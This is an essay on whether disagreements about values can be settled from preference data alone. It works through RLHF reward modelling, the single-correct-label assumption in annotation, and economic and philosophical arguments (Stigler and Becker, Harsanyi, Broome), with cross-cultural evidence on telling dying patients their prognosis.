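# Can disagreement about values be resolved from preference data alone, or does it need context and deliberation?

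## Preferences, values and what it means to resolve a disagreement

People disagree about what is good and what is right, and families, hospitals and governments often have to act before the disagreement is resolved. One way to decide is to collect people's choices and combine them by a rule, as elections do. Much of the training of present-day chatbots also works this way, using records of which of two replies people preferred. Another way is to have people talk, as juries and citizens' assemblies do. Participants give their reasons, hear other people's, and may change their minds about what they want.

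Each approach has a body of theory behind it. Social choice theory, a branch of welfare economics, studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one collective choice. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Deliberative theory, a branch of political philosophy, studies what people can achieve by exchanging reasons, and under what conditions. The two differ on whether a record of what people chose is enough to settle a disagreement about values, or whether one also needs to know the circumstances they had in mind, their reasons, and what they would think after hearing others.

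### The terms

A *preference* is one person's ranking of one option above another. The everyday word means more than this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a ranking can represent a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. A man who no longer enjoys cigarettes and thinks he ought to stop, but still lights one after dinner, prefers smoking in the first sense but not in the other two.

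A *value* is a standard a person uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake, not only as a means. This definition comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) illustrates it with someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it has to allow the closeness the person wants from the evening. Both are criteria, but only the closeness is a value, because the opening hours matter only as a means. A preference is the ranking of one restaurant above another. If both restaurants shut down, that ranking no longer applies, but the person can still use the value to choose another place to meet, such as a park bench or a kitchen table.

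Klingefjord and colleagues give a harder case, in which a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. A person judging the chatbot's reply might want it to favour a particular abortion policy, which is a preference. Another might cite "tradition", which is a value in the loose sense and gives the chatbot almost no guidance. A value in Taylor's sense is more specific, such as whether the reply can help her find people in her life with more experience who could give her perspective. They admit that this definition depends on a vague line between caring about something for its own sake and caring about it as a means. People may not know which side of that line their own reasons fall on.

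*Preference data* are records of which option people chose or ranked higher, without their reasons or circumstances. *Context* means the facts about the situation, the person or the question that bear on a judgement. *Hidden context* is context that affected a judgement but is missing from the data. *Aggregation* combines many people's judgements into one by a fixed rule, such as voting or averaging. *Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons and information in which participants are willing to revise their views. A televised debate between two candidates is not deliberation in this sense, because the candidates are not willing to revise theirs.

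### One hundred people and a dying patient

Suppose a hospital asks 100 people whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the full prognosis or speak to the family first, and 60 choose telling the patient while 40 choose speaking to the family. The split could have very different explanations.

Carelessness could explain the 60 to 40 split. Some people click without reading, or take "first" to mean "instead". If 80 of the 100 people answered at random, about 40 would choose each option. If the other 20 read the question and all chose telling the patient, the result would still be about 60 to 40.

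Two people may disagree about whether to tell dying patients their full prognosis because they hold different factual beliefs. One thinks that a full prognosis takes away patients' hope and makes their last weeks worse. The other thinks that most dying patients have already guessed, and that silence only isolates them. Both may want the same thing for the patient, and evidence about how patients fare could change their minds.

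The respondents could also be picturing different patients, since the question leaves out the patient's age, state of mind, religion, and relations with the family. One respondent might imagine a clear-headed woman of sixty who has asked for the truth, while another imagines a frightened man of ninety whose daughters have dealt with his doctors for years, at his request. If both respondents considered both patients, they might agree about each. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a big source of apparent disagreement about values, because people live in different contexts and their values fit the lives they lead. Professional context matters too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that a nurse's training may stress holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while a physician's may stress accurate diagnosis and treatment, even though both professions accept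 principles such as autonomy. Pooling the two groups' answers may hide this difference.

Finally, the respondents could hold different values. Two people might picture the same patient and believe the same facts, yet one thinks nobody has a right to know that a person is dying before that person does, while the other thinks a family should bear such news together and shield its weakest member.

A real split would presumably have several causes, and their proportions matter because they need different remedies. An attention check deals with careless clicking but not with a clash of values. A more exact question would keep people from answering with different patients in mind, but it would not correct a false belief about how patients react to bad news.

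### Three meanings of "resolve"

Some of the quarrel over whether choices are enough comes from people using "resolve" for different achievements.

A disagreement can be resolved in three senses. In the first, the people involved come to agree. The hundred respondents talk, and afterwards ninety-five of them give the same answer. In the second, the group only has to reach a decision. The hospital votes and adopts a policy of telling the patient, and forty people still think the policy is wrong. In the third, the disagreement only has to be recorded accurately. The hospital finds out, for example, that thirty of the forty were thinking of patients who wanted their families told first, and writes this down. Nobody has changed their mind and there is no policy yet, but anyone who has to write one now knows what the dispute is about.

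A disagreement can be resolved in one of these senses but not the others. A vote produces a decision without agreement, and social pressure can produce agreement but make the record inaccurate, if the forty fall silent without changing their minds. So whether preference data can resolve a disagreement depends on which sense is meant. There is a good case that choices alone are enough to decide between two options. Majority rule needs nothing else, and a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May shows that it is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and responds to a gain in support. The case is much weaker for recording the disagreement accurately, since a tally of 60 to 40 is consistent with every explanation above.

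### Whether choices are enough

In economics, the view that choices are enough comes from the theory of revealed preference, which Li traces to Paul Samuelson's work of the 1940s. Economists in this tradition infer what people prefer from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that several theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that any preference ranking that meets certain consistency conditions can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

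There is a good case for inferring preferences from choices, because choices are observable and reasons are mostly self-reports. Psychologists have documented a gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. Li raises this as a problem for learning values from preferences, but it is equally a problem for learning them from interviews. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics, concede that the assumption behind revealed preference has been "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. However, the theorems cover only people whose choices are consistent, and Li cites two 2019 experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that the standard models of rational preference rule out.

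AI researchers adopted much of this outlook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue against it, call it "preferentist" and state it as four claims: people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences; rational agents maximise expected utility; an AI system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences; and it serves many people well by satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They present these claims as a cluster of views and say that most approaches adopt two or more.

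For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% let preferences stand in for values, and that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The sample probably leaned towards preferences, because the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems from human feedback. It also stops in 2024. Different readers had to judge what counted as a definition, and they agreed about 75% of the time.

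The opposing view is that choices leave out the most important information. The economist Amartya Sen argued that they carry too little information to measure how people benefit, and theorists of deliberation add that a choice may change once the chooser has heard other people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from the person's own ambition or from pressure by others. In a similar example about groups, one community ranks free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because abuse damages people's dignity and safety. People can argue about and refine these positions, but a list of rankings reduces them to something like a difference in taste.

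Defenders of preferences reply that the data can be cleaned by discounting choices made under addiction, in ignorance or by mistake. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody then has to decide which choices to discount, and that this decision depends on a view of what is good for people, which the choices themselves do not supply. I think much of the dispute depends on this exchange, and that the critics have the stronger argument. But they acknowledge that their remedy, richer models of people's values, is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The critics inside AI research are also a fairly small circle. Zhi-Xuan, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman all co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*.

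### How preference data trains an AI system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Finally, they have the language model produce many replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but they still learn from the same kind of preference comparisons.

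The comparisons come from annotators, who judge items, usually for pay, to produce data for developers. An annotator sees a prompt with two replies and marks the better one. Some early projects offered an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that the developers reduced these answers to A or B before training the reward model, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

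To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small component that outputs one number per reply. They link these numbers to the annotators' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two replies, e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), and P(a over b) is the predicted probability that an annotator picks a. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11 and 10 lead to the same prediction as 1 and 0.

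Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies to the prognosis question, one advising telling the patient and the other advising speaking to the family first. The reward model starts with a score of 1 for "tell the patient" and 0 for "family first". Since e^1 is about 2.72 and e^0 is 1, the formula gives "tell the patient" a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. That is too high, because only 60 of the 100 annotators chose it. Training corrects this with a penalty, which for each annotator is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to that annotator's choice. The average penalty over all 100 annotators depends on the gap between the two scores as follows.

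| Gap between the scores | Predicted share for "tell the patient" | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.713 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 |

The penalty is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed one, which happens when the gap between the scores is 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Training moves the scores towards that gap.

The standard reading of the 0.405, which Lambert sets out, is that each reply has one underlying strength and the annotators' choices are a noisy reflection of it. This treats the forty who chose the family as random variation around a single true ranking. That reading suits people who clicked carelessly, but it fits poorly if the forty pictured a different patient, and even more poorly if they think a family should bear such news together. One can instead treat the number as just a summary of the shares,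 but then it describes a particular group of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about pooled comparisons in general, arguing that the resulting score is not a neutral "human preference" and depends on how the developers sampled people and on the formula they fitted.

The annotators' reasons are lost even earlier. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains, this type of training uses only the annotator's verdict on each pair, not the considerations that decided it or how much each one weighed. The model can partly compensate by finding patterns across many similar pairs. For instance, if annotators tend to favour the family when the prompt mentions a very old patient, the scores can come to reflect that. But this works only when the prompt mentions the patient's age, and the hospital's question did not.

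## The assumption that everyone shares the same values

Developers use a reward model's single score for everyone, regardless of whose judgements it is based on. One defence of this practice is that people share the same underlying values. On that view, the sixty people who would tell the dying patient and the forty who would speak to the family first agree about what matters.

People who say that everyone has the same values can mean three different things. The *same-verdicts claim* is that people reach the same judgements, apart from careless mistakes. If the hundred respondents read the hospital's question carefully enough, they would all give the same answer. The weaker *shared-values claim* is that people apply the same basic values in different circumstances, so their verdicts can differ. On this view, everyone wants dying patients to be treated honestly and kept comfortable, but families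 and illnesses vary. The *convergence claim* is that people would come to agree if they had all the relevant information and reasoned well, whatever they think now. A survey in which people give different answers counts against the same-verdicts claim, but not against the other two.

### Stigler and Becker on tastes

The best-known defence of the shared-values claim is an economics paper, Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose title is the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. Most people take this to mean that argument has to stop once a dispute turns out to be about taste. Stigler and Becker propose instead that there is nothing to argue about because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone and will still be there next year.

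Stigler and Becker start from the claim that people want more basic things than the goods they buy, whereas the older theory held that people want the goods themselves. They call these basic things commodities, and hold that households produce them from bought goods, time and skill. For example, a concertgoer uses a ticket, an evening and a trained ear to produce "music appreciation".

The next premise is that each commodity has a "shadow price", the cost to a household, in money and time, of producing one more unit. Suppose a practised listener and a novice both value an hour of their time at $20. If the practised listener gets four units of appreciation from an hour of Bach and the novice gets one, the shadow price of a unit is $5 for the practised listener and $20 for the novice.

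Experience changes these prices. Listening to music builds skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, and that skill makes later listening more productive. Heroin has the opposite effect, because using it reduces the user's capacity for euphoria and so raises the price of each later unit of euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price, he takes more heroin over time while getting less euphoria.

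The final premise is that everyone ranks the commodities themselves in the same way, and that this ranking does not change. If so, a person who loves concerts and a person who avoids them can have identical tastes, and behave differently because the prices they face, their incomes, or their past experiences differ.

Stigler and Becker explain custom, advertising and fashion in the same way. For instance, when a society changes permanently, old people keep to their customs more than young people do. They argue that the old have fewer years left to make the effort of learning new ways worthwhile, whereas the usual explanation is that the young are more easily tempted by novelty.

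Different circumstances could also explain the disagreement over the dying patient. A family that lives close by and has nursed relatives before can bear bad news together without much difficulty. This is hard for a patient whose children live abroad. Two patients could therefore care equally about honesty and comfort and still want different things from their doctors.

The argument depends on the final premise, which Stigler and Becker do not try to prove. They write that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. They object to explanations that appeal to taste because a change in taste can account for any change in behaviour. This is good advice for economists, who will probably learn more by looking for a hidden price than by giving up, but it is a weaker reason to believe that tastes are alike. Hidden capital can also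 account for almost anything, because nobody can observe a stock of music capital directly. Stigler and Becker also say that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which looks very much like a difference in taste.

### Harsanyi's single function

The economist John Harsanyi reached a related claim from a different problem. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines that he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare his friends' enjoyment, although he can look into only his own mind.

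This would be easy if everyone got the same satisfaction from the same things, but they do not. Harsanyi's first premise is that these differences have causes, such as a person's genes, education and life experience. He puts the causes for person i into a list, R_i. His second premise is that the psychological laws by which such causes produce likes and dislikes are the same for everyone. One function then covers everybody:

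U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

Here A_i stands for the resources person i has, U_i(A_i) for how well off i is with them, and V for the shared laws. Harsanyi called the idea behind this the "similarity postulate". Under it, we may assume that another person would react much as we would, once we have allowed for differences in taste and upbringing.

He did not think anyone knew what V looks like. He expected people to make significant errors in estimating it, especially for someone from a very different culture. He admitted that if a group of people claimed to love a kind of abstract art that did not move him, he might never find out whether they enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

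People can share the same function V and still disagree about a great deal. Suppose R records whether a person grew up in a household that shielded the sick from bad news. V could then give a higher value to "family first" for people who did and to "tell the patient" for people who did not. This would explain their disagreement but not resolve it.

Getting from a shared function to agreement takes a further step, which some economists took by asking people to rank whole lives, including the character of the person living them. These rankings are called *extended preferences*. For example, someone might compare being an academic, with an academic's character and pay, to being a financial adviser, with an adviser's character and pay. Kenneth Arrow suggested that everyone should rank such lives the same way if the descriptions are complete. Serge-Christophe Kolm's reasoning for this was that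 anything that causes two people's preferences to differ can be added to the description of what they are ranking, until nothing remains that could make them differ.

### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome thinks that this step is a mistake, and his title states why. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, uses the example of a person who cares about comfort and excitement, and who gives comfort more weight with age. At age t, this formula represents the person's preferences:

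U = (t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement)

Now divide the whole formula by t/100. At any given age this multiplies every result by the same positive number, so whichever combination of comfort and excitement came out higher before still does. The two formulas therefore represent exactly the same preferences. But for someone with 50 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, using natural logarithms, they give these results:

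| Age | First formula | Second formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2.95 | 7.37 |
| 60 | 3.27 | 5.45 |

The first number rises with age and the second falls, so neither can show whether the person would like to be older. The person is choosing between comfort and excitement, and age is only a cause of that preference.

Personal characteristics in Harsanyi's function, like age here, determine which ranking a person has. If V assigns a higher number to the adviser's life with the adviser's character than to the academic's life with the academic's character, the two numbers come from different rankings, so the comparison need not match anybody's preference.

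Broome also argues from his own case. He prefers an academic's life because it offers some chance of adding to knowledge, and he expects that a financial adviser would prefer her own. He knows he would not value knowledge as he does now if he had her character. But he does value it, and he cannot put that aside when he compares the two lives. Even if the descriptions of the lives include the causes of his values, those causes still influence his comparison.

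Another argument for identical rankings is that if Broome had all of the adviser's characteristics, nothing of him would be left. How good that life would be "for him" is then just how good it is for her, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines having it. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore prefer the same life, because that follows only if people always prefer what is better for them. At most, he says, the argument could apply to rational and well-informed people. He doubts even that, because there may be no fact about which of the two lives is better.

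Broome's objection seems right, but it only rules out inferring that everyone ranks lives alike from Harsanyi's claim that the same psychological laws govern everyone. The claim itself may well be true. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi accepted that different observers comparing the same two people might reach "somewhat different conclusions", though he expected them to be close most of the time. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find extended preferences less puzzling than other philosophers have, but they too conclude that such preferences are not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being.

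### One correct label

Standard reward model training assumes more than Harsanyi did. His function includes a variable, R, for the person's characteristics, but a standard reward model has no variable for the annotator. People usually interpret its scores by treating the forty as random variation around one true ranking. That interpretation fits the same-verdicts claim, but the shared-values claim is not enough to justify it.

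Developers worked this way long before chatbots. To build a system that detects abusive posts, they asked several annotators whether each post was abusive and kept one answer, usually the majority's. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators, calls this the "single ground truth" assumption.

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a more refined method in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody sees, and that each annotator has some error rate. The method estimates the true labels from the answers, uses those labels to estimate each annotator's error rate, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change. In a simple version with two labels, a vote from an annotator with estimated accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so a vote from an annotator with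 90% accuracy counts more than five times as much as a vote from one with 60%.

This works well when annotators score low because they are careless. But the method measures accuracy against labels it infers from the annotators' own answers. If the same forty people side with the family in question after question about dying patients, it will rate them as error-prone, however carefully they thought.

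In their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie", Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption of one correct label. They had asked people whether sentences from medical texts expressed a given relation between two terms, such as a drug treating a disease. People disagreed more about sentences that only hinted at the relation than about those that stated it plainly. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information about the sentence, and that developers lose this information when they keep a single label. Their list of seven myths about annotation begins with "one truth" and includes the belief that disagreement is bad and that developers should reduce it.

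Their examples mostly concern ambiguous language, but later critics extended the point to differences between people. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that developers confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. If she belongs to the community that a post is about, she may understand the post better than the other annotators, and the average answer may be the prejudiced one.

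There is still a good reason to combine answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A method that kept every answer as a sincere opinion would also keep the inconsistent ones. Researchers have moved towards predicting how a range of people would answer, using datasets that record who gave each judgement. However, Fleisig and colleagues noted in 2024 that most papers on the new methods still checked their results against majority labels.

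### Evidence from other cultures

If everyone reached the same verdicts, answers to a question like the hospital's should not depend much on who is answering. In 1995, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues put almost exactly this question to 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether doctors should tell a patient about a cancer that has spread, and about a terminal prognosis.

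| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient the terminal prognosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% |
| African American | 88% | 63% |
| European American | 87% | 69% |

Carelessness is unlikely to explain differences this large, and ethnicity remained the main factor after the researchers controlled for others. Still, almost half of the Korean Americans wanted the patient to know the diagnosis, so ethnicity is a poor guide to any one person's answer. The survey also doesn't disprove the claim that everyone shares the same values, since a daughter who keeps the diagnosis from her father may want to spare him suffering just as much as one who tells him.

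The psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi found much more agreement in 2001, using surveys that asked about values directly. People rated items such as "honest" or "social power" as guiding principles in their lives, and Schwartz and Bardi grouped the items into ten broad values. Average rankings were very similar across representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and the pattern recurred among schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average for all cultures.

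This is the best evidence for the shared-values claim, but it consists of country averages, and individuals can differ a lot from their country's average. The values are also very broad, so two people who both put benevolence first can still disagree about whether it is benevolent to tell a dying man the truth.

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, visitors chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that contained many Asian countries. People in poorer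 countries with weaker institutions were also more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. The sample was far from representative, since people chose to take part and many of them were young, educated men.

None of these studies measured the circumstances behind people's answers in much detail. Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, came closer. Their field researchers ran bargaining games with real money in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a first player who also cared only about money would offer as little as possible.

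People departed from this selfish model in all 15 societies, but in different ways. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to a little under 60% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some players among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift in these societies puts the receiver under an obligation.

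Henrich and colleagues found that how much people traded in markets and how much they gained from working together in daily life explained a substantial part of the variation between societies. Offers were higher where there was more of either. This supports the claim that people share the same values. But individuals' own economic and demographic circumstances did not consistently explain how they played. We would expect these circumstances to matter more if people simply adjusted the same values to their own situations. It is more likely that players followed the norms of their society.

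Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who led the project, explains in a later essay (Henrich, 2016) that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favouring their family and local network over strangers, rather than being mean. The offers fit two interpretations equally well. People may share the same generosity but direct it at different people, or loyalty to kin and fairness to strangers may be different values that societies rank differently.

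### Whether the shared-values claim can be tested

A defender of the shared-values claim can attribute any difference between people to some circumstance. In Harsanyi's function, for example, let R be a person's name, and let V(A, R) be the value that the person with that name gives to A. V is then the same for everyone, even if no two people agree about anything. So the existence of a shared function doesn't show that people share values unless there are limits on what R can include.

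In 1961 Donald Oken found that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues gave a similar questionnaire to doctors at a hospital in Rochester, New York, and 97% preferred to tell them. One explanation is that treatment had improved, so a diagnosis was no longer so close to a death sentence. Another is that doctors had come to care more about patients' right to decide for themselves. The two surveys cannot show whether the doctors' circumstances or their values changed, and both may have.

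The claim becomes testable if its defenders say in advance which circumstance explains a difference. If better treatment was the cause, doctors should have started disclosing the cancers that became treatable first, while still hiding the others. Stigler and Becker make some testable predictions, for example that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use of it only slightly, and that a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce use a lot. But a correct prediction supports one explanation of one difference, and cannot show that every difference has the same kind of explanation.

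Defenders also have to decide what counts as a circumstance, and Broome's distinction helps. The patient's request for the truth is a fact about the case, which two people who disagree can both take into account. A respondent's childhood in a home where nobody spoke of death is a cause of her view. It may explain why she chose the family, but it gives somebody with a different childhood no reason to agree with her. If childhoods count as circumstances, no evidence could count against the shared-values claim, but the claim would no longer help settle what to do. If only facts about the case count, the hospital can test the claim by describing one patient in full to all hundred respondents and seeing how many of the forty still want to speak to the family first.

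## Disagreements that come from different circumstances and not from error

Describing one patient in full to all hundred respondents would help, but it could also mislead the hospital. Suppose the patient is a clear-headed woman of sixty who has asked for the truth. A respondent who thinks doctors should always tell patients everything would tell her, and so would one who thinks doctors should do whatever the patient wants. Their answers would match, even though they would disagree about a patient who had asked not to know. To find out why people gave different answers, the hospital has to learn which patients they pictured and have them judge more than one.

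### One standard, two verdicts

Whether a respondent approves of an option depends on the option and on the context:

verdict = S(option, context)

Here S is the standard the respondent applies, which makes each option right or wrong in each context.

Take two respondents, Anna and Ben, who both think that doctors should deliver bad news in the way the patient has asked for. Anna pictured the woman of sixty. Ben pictured the frightened man of ninety whose daughters deal with his doctors at his request. Their shared standard gives these verdicts:

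| Option | Woman of sixty | Man of ninety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the patient | right | wrong |
| Speak to the family first | wrong | right |

Anna and Ben gave the hospital opposite answers, and both were right by the standard they share, but the hospital's records would look the same if their values conflicted.

Whole societies can differ in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If conditions in those societies differ, both judgements could follow from principles they share. The philosopher John Mackie, who denied that there are objective moral facts, noticed this possibility but thought it mattered little.

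Anna and Ben may still disagree if the hospital insists on one rule for everybody. Anna may think most dying patients resemble the woman, while Ben thinks most resemble the man. The hospital can settle this factual dispute by finding out what its patients ask for. It can also avoid the dispute by writing a rule that depends on each patient's wishes.

### Exchanging contexts

A test can show whether different contexts caused a disagreement. Anna and Ben each answer the original question and write a description of the patient they had in mind. Without seeing each other's answers, they swap descriptions and answer again for the other's patient. Anna has already answered "tell" for the woman and Ben "family first" for the man, so only their answers about the other's patient are still unknown.

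| Result | Anna on the man of ninety | Ben on the woman of sixty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full convergence | family first | tell |
| Partial convergence | tell | tell |
| Partial convergence | family first | family first |
| No convergence | tell | family first |

If Anna and Ben fully converge, agreeing about both patients, then the different contexts explain their original disagreement. They may still have different standards, such as if Anna cares about what patients ask for and Ben about sparing them distress. They would then agree about these two patients but disagree about a frightened man who insists on knowing everything, so the hospital should try more cases before concluding that their values match.

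They may converge only partly, agreeing about one patient but not the other. If both would tell the woman but only Anna would tell the man, the hospital can ask them about his case. Anna may doubt that he made his request freely, or may think that no request justifies telling his daughters first.

If neither person changes their answer, imagining different patients did not cause their disagreement. Their values may conflict, but they may also hold different beliefs about how patients react to bad news, or the descriptions may still omit something important.

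Careless answers can look like convergence. Suppose context makes no difference to anyone, but a quarter of answers change at random when people answer a second time, roughly the rate of inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite. Both members of a pair would then switch 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4), and exactly one would switch 38% of the time. So 44% of pairs would appear to converge at least partly. The hospital can correct for this by also asking people to judge their own patient a second time and measuring how often they contradict themselves.

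### Duncker on what an act means

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker raised a similar question about whole societies in 1939. Ethical relativists argued that societies judge the same practices differently, and Duncker asked whether the practices really were the same. His example, retold in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (Ragsdale, 2003), was lending money at interest. In biblical times people usually borrowed because they were in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest exploited them. Under capitalism people borrow to invest in production, and interest gives the lender a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that the meaning of lending had changed, not people's judgment of usury.

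He used the "situational meaning" of an act to mean the features of the situation, as the person understands it, that bear on what the person does. This goes beyond the facts that Anna and Ben exchanged. In one family, telling a dying father the truth may mean treating him as the head of the household, while in another it may mean that his children have given up on him. A written description of the father can leave this out, so two people could exchange descriptions and still be judging different acts.

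People's answers to surveys about values may also reflect differences in what they take the values to mean. In a 1985 study, Ragsdale asked people to rank values by importance and explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked "equality" high tended to define it differently from those who ranked it low. This makes some disagreements look smaller, but it also casts doubt on the agreement that Schwartz and Bardi found across nations. As Ragsdale points out, Schwartz's surveys assume that each value means the same to everyone.

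Duncker went further and proposed that whenever people value an act differently, they also understand it differently. This works well for lending, since anyone can check what a loan is for, but less well for abortion, which Ragsdale applies it to. Opponents of abortion generally believe the fetus is fully human and supporters generally deny it, so on Duncker's account they are judging different acts. But two people can know the same biology and still disagree about whether a fetus counts as fully human. That disagreement is a large part of the moral dispute, and calling it a difference in meaning does little to resolve it.

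### Brandt among the Hopi

One way to refute Duncker's proposal would be to find two groups who understand an act in the same way and still judge it differently. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for such a case in his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, published in 1954. Doris and Stich explain that existing studies of other cultures were little use for this, because they rarely showed how much of a moral disagreement came from religious or other factual beliefs.

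In Brandt's best-known example, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One Hopi informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt expected many white Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. He found that the Hopi did not think animals were insensitive to pain or would be rewarded after death for their suffering. If anything, they seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", although he warned that fieldwork of this kind left room for doubt.

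The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that such cases prove much less than Brandt thought. Drawing on Duncker, she held that acts and words have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider can never be certain that the two sides are judging the same thing, a difficulty she called "insuperable".

Doris and colleagues reply to Moody-Adams in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* that careful observation and interviews can establish what people mean. They add that if she were right, nobody could use such evidence to show that cultures agree either. This second reply seems decisive against anyone who cites her in support of shared values. However, Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about, and "nobody objects" is weaker than a considered judgement that the children's play is acceptable.

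### The culture of honour

In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias took up Brandt's argument with evidence from a single country, the United States. They were arguing against moral realists, who hold that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Realists usually attribute moral disagreement to shortcomings such as ignorance, bias or self-interest, and Doris and Plakias call such accounts "defusing explanations". They argued that these explanations do not easily account for one difference between white northerners and white southerners.

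The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied this difference in the 1990s. They proposed that the American South has a "culture of honour", in which a man has to answer an insult, with violence if necessary. Many of the white settlers there came from herding families in remote parts of Britain. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so a reputation for violence helped protect it.

Nisbett and Cohen's team sent hundreds of employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car because his family needed money. Among the 112 who replied, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers, but both groups treated the car thief alike.

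In another experiment, an assistant bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Southerners' levels of cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, rose by about 85%, compared with about 35% for northerners. Among students who were not insulted, levels rose by about 40% in both groups.

The letter experiment resembles an exchange of contexts, because employers in both regions read about the same man. Doris and colleagues argue that northerners and southerners would agree on the relevant facts, such as whether the applicant had been insulted. Self-interest does not seem to explain the difference either, since southerners would presumably excuse anyone in the applicant's position.

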